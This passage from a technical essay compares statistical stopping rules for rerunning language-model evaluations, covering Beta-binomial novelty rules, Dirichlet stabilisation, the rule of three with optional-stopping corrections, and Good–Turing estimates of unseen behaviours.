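The number of runs required therefore grows with the square of the number of minima. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) calls such rules inefficient for functions with many minima, for much the same reason. The older rule needs fewer runs than the 2026 rule at τ = 5% until about 14 behaviours have appeared, and more after that.

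The rule's more serious problem for evaluators is that it stops after seven identical runs. In the four-behaviour example, the chance that the first seven runs are all refusals is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, and an evaluator who saw this would conclude that the model always refuses. The rule can also fail when there are more minima. The crystal had six, for which the formula requires 92 searches, but according to the study, a third of random-sampling trials would still have missed at least one.

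### The novelty rate falls as behaviours appear

The Beta model assumes that every run has the same chance of showing a new behaviour, but the true chance is the combined probability of the behaviours not yet seen, which drops with each discovery. In the four-behaviour example, it starts at 100%, falls to 30% if the first run is a refusal, and then falls to 10% after the first partial answer.

The error is usually in the cautious direction. Let Uₜ be the unseen share after t runs. The proof takes two lines:

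1. Under i.i.d. sampling, run t is new with probability Uₜ₋₁, and the unseen share never rises, so Uₜ₋₁ ≥ Uₙ for every t up to n.
2. Therefore E[K] = E[U₀] + E[U₁] + … + E[Uₙ₋₁] ≥ n × E[Uₙ], and dividing by n gives E[K/n] ≥ E[Uₙ].

On average, then, the share of runs so far that showed a new behaviour is at least as large as the chance that the next run will show one. The flat prior makes the estimate more cautious by pulling it towards one half, which raises it once fewer than half of the runs have shown a new behaviour.

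The lifetime rate can be much higher than the chance that the next run shows something new. In the four-behaviour example, 100 runs show 3.63 behaviours on average, so the lifetime rate is about 3.6%, roughly ten times the average next-run chance of 0.37%. The 2026 rule at τ = 5% nominally allows a 5% risk that the novelty rate is above the tolerance. In this example, the chance of stopping with an unseen share above 5% is only about 3 in a million, because the clarifying questions would have to stay unseen for more than 100 runs.

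This caution requires extra runs. Suppose a model has ten equally likely behaviours. On average, all ten will have appeared after about 29 runs, and after 100 runs the chance that any is still missing is below 0.03%. The 2026 rule continues until run 335 because it still counts the ten discoveries against stopping, long after they have stopped being informative about the next run. The rule uses only the number of discoveries and ignores when they happened. Ten new behaviours in the first 30 runs of 300 have the same effect as ten spread evenly over all 300, although the second record is much more worrying because new behaviours were still appearing late in the sequence.

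The proof compares averages after a fixed number of runs, so a particular record can still be misleading. If half of a model's replies are refusals and the other half are each one of a kind, the unseen share stays at 50%. But about one evaluator in a thousand will get only refusals in ten runs and calculate an expected novelty rate of 17%.

Evaluators who check the rule after every run have many chances to stop on a lucky record like this, a problem called *optional stopping*. Suppose 5% of replies are always one of a kind, so the unseen share never falls. An evaluator who keeps checking the 2026 rule's first condition at τ = 5% will then certainly meet it eventually, although it could take a very long time. The 95% in the rule is a degree of belief that depends on the flat prior and the constant-rate model, and it does not guarantee that only 5% of such stops will be wrong.

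The proof also depends on i.i.d. runs. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026) explains why restarts of k-means++, a popular algorithm for grouping data, meet this condition. Each restart draws its starting points from the same distribution, independently of the others, and everything after that is deterministic. Language model runs also meet the condition if each run gets fresh random numbers and nothing else changes. In community detection, the order in which the software lists the nodes can also affect the result, so Morea and De Stefano shuffle the nodes before every run.

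### The 2025 rule: stable after 29 different answers in 29 runs

Morea and De Stefano (2025), in *A comprehensive framework for solution space exploration in community detection*, replaced the novelty rate with a model of how often each known partition occurs. The model uses the *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to any number. If the partitions seen so far have occurred c₁, c₂, …, c_K times, the posterior for their probabilities is

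Dirichlet(γ₀ + c₁, γ₀ + c₂, …, γ₀ + c_K)

where γ₀ is a small prior count, the same for every partition. This gives each known partition an estimated probability and a credible interval. The search ends when any of these conditions holds:

- *Stabilisation*: the widest credible interval is no wider than 0.1.
- *Separation*: the lower limit for one partition is above the upper limits for all the others.
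- The number of runs reaches 50.

They tested five algorithms on a network of 648 organisations involved in hydrogen projects. The table's last column, which was not part of their analysis, applies the standard Beta update, (K + 1)/(n + 2), to their counts.

| Algorithm | Runs | Distinct partitions | Reason for stopping | Expected novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walktrap | 18 | 1 | Stabilisation | 10% |
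| Louvain | 29 | 29 | Stabilisation | 97% |
| Label Propagation | 29 | 29 | Stabilisation | 97% |
| Leiden | 50 | 11 | Limit of 50 runs | 23% |
| Infomap | 50 | 13 | Limit of 50 runs | 27% |

Louvain gave a different partition on each of its 29 runs, yet it met the rule's criterion for having stabilised. The same happened with Label Propagation. Leiden and Infomap repeated partitions far more often but never met the criterion.

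This happens because the width of an interval measures how precisely the evaluator knows the frequency of one partition. If a partition has occurred once in 29 runs, its probability is almost certainly low, so its interval is narrow. With a prior count of 1 and central 95% intervals, a series in which every run is different meets the criterion at the 26th run. The reported figure of 29 suggests that the software used a slightly different prior or interval. Either way, any process that never repeats itself will pass, and always at the same run. This includes a language model that words every reply differently, if the evaluator counts each distinct text as a behaviour.

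The Dirichlet model also assigns probability only to the partitions already seen, leaving none for unseen ones. After 29 different partitions in 29 runs, it divides all the probability among those 29, although the next run would very probably have shown a thirtieth.

A version of the birthday problem shows how much was probably missing. If an algorithm has M possible partitions, the chance that 29 i.i.d. runs all differ is highest when the partitions are equally likely. Even then, the chance is below 5% if M is less than 146. The data therefore suggest that Louvain had at least 146 partitions available on this network, and perhaps vastly more. With 146 equally likely partitions, the unseen share after these 29 would be 80%.

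Morea and De Stefano sort results into five types and put Louvain and Label Propagation under "Sparse", the type with many partitions that each have a low probability. They did not conclude that Louvain's list was complete. The label marks the list as unreliable, but a reader who sees only that the search converged by stabilisation could easily think it is reliable.

Their justification for the limit of 50 runs doesn't fit the table either. They argue that most cases converge earlier and that the rest are Sparse, so more runs wouldn't change the classification. But in this test, the two Sparse cases converged at 29 runs, and the table classes the two cases that reached the limit as "Multiple", meaning several partitions with comparable probabilities. Fifty runs also have a 60% chance of missing a behaviour with a probability of 1%.

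The separation criterion can stop the search even sooner. Suppose that 20 runs of the four-behaviour example give 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 clarifying questions. With a prior count of 1, the 95% interval for refusals runs from 0.45 to 0.83, and the interval for partial answers ends at 0.40. These intervals don't overlap, so the search stops. The chance that 20 runs miss the fourth behaviour, full compliance, is 82%.

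The 2026 rule avoids the problem with Louvain. After 29 new results in 29 runs, its posterior is Beta(30, 1), which puts almost all of the probability on novelty rates near 1, so the search continues. The rule can still miss partitions, as Morea found more by another method after the rule had stopped the search.

### Rules that look for the commonest or the best answer

The separation criterion would make sense for a different purpose, finding the most common result. Developers often want to know this about language models. On maths problems, for example, they can improve accuracy by sampling several answers and submitting the most common one, a method called self-consistency. They can save money by stopping as soon as one answer is clearly ahead.

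Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) derive a rule for when to stop rerunning in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*. They assume that answers are i.i.d. and that the shape of the distribution is known in advance, such as 50% for the most probable answer and 20% for the next, but not which answer is which. After each run, they calculate the posterior probability that the answer seen most often so far is the most probable one, and stop when it reaches the required confidence.

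With only two possible answers, the rule reduces to waiting for a large enough lead. If the commonest answer has probability p₁ and the evaluator accepts an error probability δ, the required lead is

log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p₁/(1 − p₁)), rounded up

For p₁ = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.5, so the evaluator stops when one answer is four ahead.

In a simulation with eight possible answers, Huang and colleagues set the probabilities at 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1%, and ran each rule 10,000 times. At a required confidence of 95%, the exact rule stopped after 12 runs on average and identified the most common answer 96.2% of the time. An older rule, which updates a Beta distribution without prior knowledge of the answer distribution's shape, took about 25 runs and was right 99.5% of the time.

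Twelve runs are far too few to list all eight answers. On average, 12 i.i.d. runs from this distribution show 4.4 of them, and the chance of seeing all eight is at most about 1%. A 95% chance of seeing all eight takes 366 runs, about 30 times as many as finding the most common answer takes.

The rule can stop even sooner when one answer usually dominated on earlier questions. In one test, Huang and colleagues built their prior from other questions in a set of common-sense problems. At 95% confidence, the rule then stopped after a single answer for both Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, and that answer was the model's most common one at least 95% of the time. Stopping this early is a sensible way to save money if only the most common answer matters, but it doesn't suit a search for rare behaviours, because a single run can show only one behaviour.

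Other rules stop when a better result is unlikely. The algorithm that de Amorim studied gives each restart a score, and the user keeps only the restart with the lowest score. If restarts are i.i.d., each of the first r is equally likely to score strictly lower than all the others, and at most one can. The chance that the rth restart beats all the earlier ones is therefore at most 1/r, whatever the distribution of scores. de Amorim combines this limit with estimates from the data to decide when to stop.

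An evaluator could use the same argument for the worst case. If a grader gives each run a harm score, the chance that the hundredth run scores higher than all of the previous 99 is at most 1%. The chance that it shows a new behaviour has no such limit, because a new behaviour only has to differ from the earlier ones. If a model never repeats itself, the hundredth run is certain to show a new behaviour.

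## Stopping after a fixed number of runs with nothing new

An evaluator can check whether a list of behaviours is nearly complete by freezing it and running the model again many times. If these new runs show only behaviours already on the list, unlisted behaviours probably appear in only a small share of runs. Unlike the Beta-binomial rule, this test needs no prior, doesn't assume a constant novelty rate, and works for any number of behaviours. The runs must be i.i.d., and the evaluator must fix the number of new runs before starting them.

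### The rule of three

Suppose the unseen share is U when the evaluator freezes the list. Each fresh run shows a listed behaviour with probability 1 − U, so the chance that n runs all do so is (1 − U)ⁿ. If U is at least ε, this chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 5% or less when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

Turning this round, n runs with nothing new put the unseen share below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

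with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and gives the *rule of three* its name. The approximation is always slightly larger than the exact limit, so it errs on the safe side.

| Tolerance for the unseen share | Runs for 95% confidence | Rule of three | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
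| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |

The list can come from a pilot of any length, and the evaluator can end the pilot for any reason, because only the fresh runs count towards n. A run may also show several behaviours at once, because the test depends only on whether any of them is missing from the list.

The 95% is how often the test catches a bad list, not the share of passing lists that are good. If every list an evaluator tests has an unseen share of 10%, about 0.2% of them will still go 59 runs with nothing new, and all of those passes will be wrong.

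The test also rejects many good lists. At a tolerance of 5%, a list whose true unseen share is 2.5% passes only 22% of the time, and one whose share is 0.5% passes 74% of the time. An evaluator can reject fewer good lists by deciding beforehand to allow one run with something new. This takes 93 runs instead of 59, and a list with an unseen share of 0.5% then passes 92% of the time. Adding the new behaviour to the list afterwards is safe, since it can only lower the unseen share.

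### When a support agent stops meeting new situations

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, propose this stopping rule for deciding when to stop collecting conversations. They study agents that do routine work, such as helping customers whose phones can't send picture messages. Simple rules reduce each point in a conversation to a *state*, which holds a few facts such as the kind of problem and the next check to make. A program works out the best move for each state in advance and makes those moves itself, so the language model handles only what the program can't, including any state that has never come up. They call the combination a Bellman language model.

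A new state causes them little trouble because the language model takes over. They can therefore accept a fairly high tolerance. For example, they suggest stopping after 150 conversations without a new state if 2% is acceptable.

Their main test used simulated telecom customers. They replayed 1,721 training conversations in the order they had collected them, and counted distinct items in three ways:

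| What they counted | Distinct items | Conversations with a new one, among the last 100 | Test conversations with an unseen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| States used for decisions | 69 | 0 | 2 of 965 |
| Full records of the checks made | 2,664 | 59 | 518 of 965 |
| Messages sent by the agent | 18,254 | 99 | not reported |

None of the last 179 conversations added a state, so the rule of three puts the share of conversations that would reach an unseen state below 3/179, or 1.7%. In the test conversations, the share was 0.2%. The other two rows come from the same training conversations and show no sign of levelling off, so the result depends heavily on what counts as the same state.

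Vatsa and Eiers point out that the rule assumes the number of conversations is fixed in advance, and that the 95% is only approximate for someone who checks after every conversation. They also say the count has to restart if the mix of tasks changes.

Nobody chose the number 179 in advance, which might seem to break the first condition. But they had fixed the training data beforehand and looked for the gap afterwards, and in that case the 95% still holds for i.i.d. conversations. The proof is short:

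1. For each possible list, let m be the number of runs that would reveal something new with at least 95% probability. Call the point m runs before the end of the sample that list's deadline.
2. The final claim can be false only if the final list was already in place at its own deadline and nothing new appeared after that.
3. As a list grows, its unseen share falls, so m rises and the deadline moves earlier. Time only moves forward, so at most one list in any series can be in place at its own deadline.
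4. From that deadline, the chance that the remaining runs show nothing new is at most 5%.

An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore spend all of it and apply the rule of three to the runs since the last discovery. For example, if the last new behaviour in 200 runs appears at run 12, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/188, or about 1.6%, on the share of runs that would show a behaviour not yet seen.

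However, the telecom conversations may not have been i.i.d., because Claude Opus 5.5 produced 400 of them and Qwen3.8-27B produced 1,321. If the last 179 all came from one model, they provide little evidence about whether the other might reach new states.

### What goes wrong when the evaluator keeps checking

The guarantee fails if the evaluator keeps rerunning the evaluation until a long enough stretch of runs shows nothing new. This is called optional stopping, and it can make the guarantee fail badly when a model has many behaviours.

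Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely behaviours. An evaluator stops after the first 10 runs in a row with nothing new, then uses the exact form of the rule of three to claim that the unseen share is below 26%. After j discoveries, the chance that the next 10 runs all repeat known behaviours is (j/1000)¹⁰. This chance is below 0.1% after 500 discoveries and 4.9% after 740.

The trouble is that every discovery starts another attempt. The claim is false if any of the first 740 attempts succeeds. Adding up their chances gives

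(1/1000)¹⁰ + (2/1000)¹⁰ + … + (740/1000)¹⁰ ≈ 3.34

so the evaluator can expect more than three false signals before the claim becomes true. The attempts are independent, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 96.6%. Half of all evaluators who follow this procedure will stop with 642 behaviours or fewer, which leaves at least 36% unseen.

Waiting for more runs in a row with nothing new helps, but no fixed number is enough for every model. The next table shows the results when the evaluator stops after 59 such runs and claims that the unseen share is below 5%.

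| Equally likely behaviours | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

With more behaviours, the evaluator makes more attempts while the unseen share is still too high. The problem is much smaller for models with only a few behaviours. In the earlier four-behaviour example, where full compliance has a probability of 1%, the same procedure leads to a false claim only about 0.2% of the time. But the evaluator can't assume a model has few behaviours, because the reruns are partly meant to find out how many it has.

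### A wait that grows with each discovery

The rule can be repaired by making each attempt harder to pass than the one before. Let α be the total chance of a false claim that the evaluator will accept, and let the attempt after the jth discovery have a permitted error of

δⱼ = 6α / (π²j²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so the permitted errors add up to exactly α, however many discoveries there are. The evaluator stops when the number of runs since the jth discovery reaches

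nⱼ = ln(1/δⱼ) / −ln(1 − ε), rounded up

The proof follows the one for a frozen list. After the jth discovery, the list stays the same until the next one. If its unseen share is at least ε, the chance that the next nⱼ runs show nothing new is at most (1 − ε)^nⱼ, which is no more than δⱼ. Adding these chances over all j gives at most α. The proof doesn't depend on the number of behaviours or their probabilities, so it still works if there are infinitely many behaviours.

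For a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, the required waits are:

| Discoveries so far | Permitted error | Runs with nothing new | Runs if the permitted error halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 69 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 96 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 131 | 126 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 158 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 248 | 1,410 |

Each doubling of the number of behaviours adds only about 27 runs to the wait. With the 1,000 equally likely behaviours, the evaluator will usually need more than 5,000 runs in total, and the chance of stopping with 5% or more unseen is about one in ten million. The rule is far more cautious than this case requires because its guarantee covers every possible distribution.

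The rule can still miss behaviours, within the tolerance. In the four-behaviour example, an evaluator who has seen every behaviour except full compliance stops after 111 runs with nothing new. Full compliance has a 33% chance of not appearing in those runs.

The same permitted errors also give an upper limit on the unseen share that the evaluator can quote at any time, which is useful if the budget runs out early. If m runs have shown nothing new since the jth discovery, the unseen share is below ln(1/δⱼ)/m. With 95% probability, this limit holds at every point in the series, so the evaluator can also stop, report a result and resume later. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2026) mentions the option to resume as a feature of optional stopping. An uncorrected rule does not control the error if the evaluator resumes.

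Continuous checking can greatly weaken the result. If Vatsa and Eiers had checked for a gap after every conversation, their 179 conversations with nothing new, after at most 69 discoveries, would have supported a limit of about 6.5% instead of 1.7%. To support a 1.7% limit, they would have needed a gap of about 700 conversations.

A compromise that takes fewer runs is to check only at a few totals chosen in advance, such as 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 runs. Each of the five checks can use the 99% column of the first table, because five 1% chances of error add up to 5%. For a tolerance of 5%, the evaluator can then stop at any check where the last 90 runs showed nothing new, however many behaviours have appeared.

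### The same repair in other fields

Researchers in machine learning theory worked out this kind of correction for a different problem. A program tries to learn a rule that separates valid strings of symbols from invalid ones. It proposes a rule, tests it on random strings, and revises it if one of them turns out to be a counterexample. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the number of strings that Dana Angluin's method requires for the ith test:

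qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up

where δ is the total permitted error. Each further test halves the permitted error, which starts at δ/2 and adds up to δ. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses the same method to check models of computer programs.

This scheme applies directly to a list of behaviours, where the list is the proposed rule and a new behaviour is a counterexample. The last column of the table above shows the waits, calculated with the exact logarithm instead of 1/ε. Halving needs slightly fewer runs than inverse squares after two to five discoveries, but far more after a hundred, because its wait grows in proportion to the number of discoveries.

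The two schedules are special cases of a formula in *On Semi-Stochastic Model for Multi-Stage Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), which requires ln(κₛ/δ)/ε samples at the sth attempt. Any sequence of κ values works if their reciprocals add up to 1. An evaluator who expects about 20 behaviours could choose a sequence that keeps waits short around that number, as long as they choose it before the first run.

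Control engineers have the same problem when they test a series of candidate designs against random disturbances. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) sets the sample size for each test so that, with the chosen confidence, every design that passes meets the required accuracy. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) adds that its method needs new samples for every test. The corrected rule for behaviours automatically uses new runs for each test, because it counts only the runs since the last discovery.

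### Rules that promise to find everything

Some older rules guarantee a complete list, not just a small unseen share, by assuming that every item is equally likely.

Samuel (1968), in *Sequential Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Size of a Population*, describes one that Darling and Robbins proposed. An urn holds an unknown number N of white balls. Someone draws a ball at random, paints it black if it is white, returns it and draws again. If w balls have turned up so far, the rule stops when the number of draws reaches about

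w ln w + w(D + 1)

where D is a constant. Darling and Robbins showed that, for a suitable D, the chance of having found every ball is at least 1 − α, whatever N is. Samuel also restates a limit theorem that indicates the cost. For large N, after N ln N + aN draws, the number of balls still missing roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean e⁻ᵃ. The chance that none is missing is then exp(−e⁻ᵃ), which reaches 95% when a is about 2.97. With 1,000 balls, that takes about 9,900 draws.

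Klass and Nowicki (2016), in *Sequential Search Algorithm for Estimation of the Number of Classes*, return to waiting for a gap. After the jth discovery, they stop if another A(j + 4) draws, rounded up, show nothing new. For any A of at least 2, the chance of stopping too soon is below

e^(−A) + e^(−2A) + e^(−3A)

for any number of classes. An error of 5% requires A to be about 3.04, so the wait is 16 draws after the first discovery and 43 after the tenth.

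These waits can be so short, and grow in proportion to j, because all classes are assumed to be equally probable. If j classes have appeared and at least one is missing, the unseen share must be at least 1/(j + 1). Ruling out a share that large takes a number of draws roughly proportional to j + 1. Without equal probabilities, the missing class could be as rare as one in a billion, and these waits would be too short to rule it out.

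Mizuno, Ali and Komatsuzaki (2025), in *Enumeration algorithms for combinatorial problems using Ising machines*, developed a similar rule for a practical purpose. An Ising machine is a device that searches for good solutions to problems with a vast number of possible combinations, such as scheduling. It works by random sampling, so repeated runs can return different solutions that are equally good, and users may want all of them. First published in 2024, the rule sets a deadline for finding m distinct solutions:

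m ln(mκ/ε) runs, rounded up

Here ε is the permitted chance of missing a solution, and κ is a correction for checking at many deadlines. For ε = 1%, κ is only about 1.14. In the paper's example, the machine must have produced two solutions by run 11 and three by run 18. If it has produced only two by run 18, the search stops and reports those two.

Mizuno and colleagues prove that the error stays below ε by adding up the chances of missing each deadline. The correction can be so small because the machine is extremely unlikely to miss the early deadlines when there are many equally likely solutions. With ten solutions and a permitted error of 5%, the search normally ends at run 65, whereas the corrected rule for an unseen share of 5% would require another 158 runs after the tenth discovery.

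Language models rarely produce all their behaviours equally often. In the four-behaviour example with ε = 1%, the Ising-machine rule can find all four only if they appear by run 25. Full compliance has only a 22% chance of appearing by then, so the rule misses at least one behaviour at least 78% of the time, although its stated failure rate is below 1%.

Mizuno and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem in their own tests. They used simulated annealing, a randomised search method, to find all the largest groups of nodes in random networks in which every node links to every other. They tested a version of the rule that keeps only the best solutions found so far, running it 100 times on each network with a permitted error of 1%. Of 274 networks with known answers, 14 had fewer than 97 fully successful runs, too few to be consistent with the guarantee. On all 14, the search found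 some solutions significantly more often than others. The failed runs usually missed only one solution, and many other networks with uneven sampling showed no such shortfall. They suggest extending the theory to allow a stated ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely solutions. An evaluator would then have to justify that ratio for behaviours that nobody has seen.

### Stopping when another run isn't worth its cost

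All the rules above control the chance of a false claim. Biologists searching for new species have also asked when further searching stops being worthwhile. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) summarises a rule by Rasmussen and Starr (1979), which stops the search when the unseen share times the value of one more discovery is no more than the cost of another observation. If a run costs one cent and a new behaviour is worth two dollars to the evaluator, the search should stop once the unseen share falls to 0.5%.

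Considering only the next run is enough to decide whether to stop. The unseen share never rises, and the rule assumes that each discovery is worth no more than the one before, so if a run isn't worth its cost now, no later run will be. The assumption about the value of discoveries may be wrong for safety evaluations, where the eleventh behaviour found could be the first dangerous one.

The rule also gives no confidence level, and it requires the unseen share, which nobody knows. Rasmussen and Starr estimate this share as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. In their calculations, the rule with this estimate compared well with the ideal rule, which uses the true share.

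## Estimating what remains unseen from behaviours seen once

Rasmussen and Starr's stopping rule uses an older estimate of the unseen share, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing. Statisticians call it the *Good–Turing estimate*. It equals f₁/n, where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of *singletons*, the behaviours that have appeared in exactly one run. If 100 runs include four singletons, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is 4%.

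*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a 1976 analysis that applied the idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary. It used the rare words in his plays and poems to argue that he knew at least 35,000 more words that never appear in them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the idea to training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

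### Why singletons carry the information

Suppose ten runs give seven refusals, two partial answers and one clarifying question. If we remove each run in turn and check whether its behaviour appears among the other nine, only the clarifying question has no match. That is one run in ten, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is 10%.

This procedure is called *leave-one-out*. The runs without a match are the ones that show singletons, so their share is always f₁/n. If runs are i.i.d., any of them was equally likely to come last, so each check simulates a new run arriving after all the others. The Bernoulli rule instead counts every run whose behaviour was new at the time, which always includes the first. Leave-one-out compares every run with the n − 1 others, so the order of the runs doesn't matter.

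The algebra is short. A behaviour with probability p appears exactly once in n runs with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all behaviours gives the average number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The sum is also the average unseen share after n − 1 runs, because a behaviour adds p to that share whenever all n − 1 runs miss it. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, uses the same identity. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample one run smaller. For the full sample, it is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n according to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). For 100 runs, that limit is 1 percentage point, but the excess can't actually be more than about 0.4. These results hold however many behaviours there are and however common each one is.

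The method also works when similarity isn't transitive. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends it to outputs compared by distance, and counts those that are further than a chosen distance from all the others. An evaluator can do this without sorting outputs into groups. In the earlier example of Chejarla's date rule, each of the three dates matches at least one other, so none is counted, whichever comes first.

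Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves error bounds for a related leave-one-out estimate of the chance that the next observation resembles something seen exactly k times. The bounds hold even when the sets of similar outputs overlap, but the definition of similarity must be fixed in advance.

### Two samples that the Bernoulli rule can't tell apart

Here are two made-up samples of 100 runs, each with ten behaviours.

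| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the behaviours appeared | All ten appeared 10 times | One appeared 91 times, nine appeared once |
| Behaviours, K | 10 | 10 |
| Singletons, f₁ | 0 | 9 |
| Expected novelty rate, Bernoulli rule | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0% | 9% |

The Bernoulli rule uses only K and n, so it gives the same stopping point for both samples. With a tolerance of 5%, that is run 335 if no new behaviours appear. This is excessive for sample A, where 100 runs would have only about a 0.003% chance of missing an eleventh behaviour with a probability of 10%. In sample B, nine of the ten behaviours appeared only once, which suggests a long tail of rare behaviours, and about one in eleven further runs should show a new one.

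Every singleton is also one of the K behaviours, so the Good–Turing estimate, f₁/n, is never higher than K/n, the share of runs that showed something new. It can exceed the Bernoulli rule's posterior mean, (K + 1)/(n + 2), only if more than half of the runs showed something new. In the earlier four-behaviour example, K/n after 100 runs was on average about ten times the unseen share, whereas the average of f₁/n was almost exactly equal to it.

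A rule that stops as soon as f₁/n falls below the tolerance can stop after only two runs. If those runs show the same behaviour, there are no singletons and the estimate is 0%. This happens 54% of the time in the four-behaviour example. De Amorim warns that a stopping rule based only on the Good–Turing estimate may stop too early, because the estimate varies so much when there are few runs.

### How far off the estimate can be

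*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* combines several earlier results into a guarantee that holds for any distribution. If U is the unseen share, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|U − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n)

The middle column below gives this limit for 95% confidence. The last column gives the much smaller typical error for the worst possible distribution.

| Runs | Guaranteed limit on the error | Typical error in the worst case |
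|---|---|---|
| 10 | 170 percentage points | 25 points |
| 100 | 52 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 0.8 points |

With ten runs, the guarantee allows an error of 1.7, which rules nothing out because the two numbers it compares both lie between 0 and 1. With 100 runs, it still allows sample A an unseen share as high as 52%. Getting the error down to 5 percentage points takes about 10,300 runs, whereas under the test behind the rule of three, 59 fresh runs with no new behaviour are enough to put the unseen share below 5%. The guarantee is so loose partly because it limits the variation of U and of f₁/n separately and then adds the two limits.

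The last column comes from *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017), which shows that for large n, the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. The typical error is the square root of this. The paper also proves that no estimator can bring the worst case below about 0.25/n, or a typical error of 5 points at 100 runs. No formula can therefore improve on Good–Turing by much if it has to work for every distribution.

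Their analysis also leads to a rough standard error that an evaluator can calculate from the sample:

√(2f₂ + f₁(1 − f₁/n)) / n

where f₂ is the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. For sample B this is 2.9 points, so the unseen share is probably somewhere between 3% and 15%. For sample A the formula gives zero, because there are no behaviours seen once or twice. Nobody should read that as certainty.

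### Why zero singletons don't prove completeness

An estimate of zero can be misleading, as the four-behaviour example shows. After 100 runs, the three common behaviours have almost certainly appeared several times each, so the estimate depends on how often full compliance, which has a probability of 1%, has appeared.

| Fully compliant replies in 100 runs | Chance | Good–Turing estimate | True unseen share |
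|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% | 1% |
| One | 37% | 1% | 0% |
| Two or more | 26% | 0% | 0% |

The estimate is right on average but wrong in almost three quarters of samples. It is zero when the sample misses full compliance, and 1% when full compliance appears once and nothing is missing. Of the samples in which no behaviour appears exactly once, 58% miss full compliance.

Good–Turing estimates the probability of unseen behaviours from the behaviours seen once, which tend to be about as rare. If a model has hundreds of rare behaviours, some will appear once, and their number is a good guide to the total probability of those still unseen. But if it has only one and the sample misses it, there are no similarly rare behaviours to estimate its probability from. The estimate is therefore better at measuring a long tail than at detecting a single rare failure, which may be what the evaluator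 cares about most.

More runs don't always fix this. They reduce the absolute error, but they also reduce the unseen share, so the estimate can still be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator avoids this problem for every distribution. The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate relative to the unseen share only under assumptions about how quickly the probabilities of rare outcomes fall.

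Singletons can also disappear because the runs aren't independent. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes a process that draws outcomes from an enormous set and repeats each one several times in a row. If each outcome is equally likely to appear two, three or four times in a row, about a third of next observations are new, however long the process runs. But only an outcome cut off at the start or end of the record can appear once, so there are at most two singletons. After 100 observations, the Good–Turing estimate of that share is therefore at most 2%. Grading errors tend to raise the estimate, because each false split adds a singleton.

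### Estimating how many behaviours exist

An evaluator may want to know how many behaviours a model has on a prompt, as well as how much probability the missing ones hold. McCabe and colleagues wanted this number because a model that gives many different answers to a factual question is more likely to be wrong. They call it the *semantic alphabet size*, and start from the formula

estimated number of behaviours = Kn/(n − f₁)

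The formula divides K by 1 − f₁/n, the estimated *coverage* of the sample. If a sample contains eight behaviours and these are 80% of all behaviours, there should be ten in total. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of all categories that have appeared. However, 1 − f₁/n estimates the total probability of the behaviours that have appeared, which equals that fraction only if all behaviours are equally likely.

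For sample B, the formula gives 1,000/91, or about 11 behaviours, which implies that a single missing behaviour accounts for the whole unseen 9%. But a behaviour that common would have only a 0.008% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. If the unseen share is about 9%, it must be spread over many behaviours, and the true total could be 50 or 5,000.

The formula also fails at both extremes. With no singletons, it returns K. When every run is different, f₁ equals n and the formula divides by zero. Other estimators use the number of behaviours seen twice, but McCabe and colleagues point out that these are undefined when that number is zero, as in sample B.

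Their solution is a hybrid that adds a second estimate, based on how similar the outputs are. An entailment model scores every pair of outputs between 0 and 1 in each direction, and the average of the two scores is the strength of the link between them. A standard calculation on the resulting network, using the eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian matrix, gives a soft count of groups. If the outputs form three groups with perfect links inside them and none between them, the count is 3. If the links are less clear-cut, the count can be a fraction. The hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or only the soft count when every run is different.

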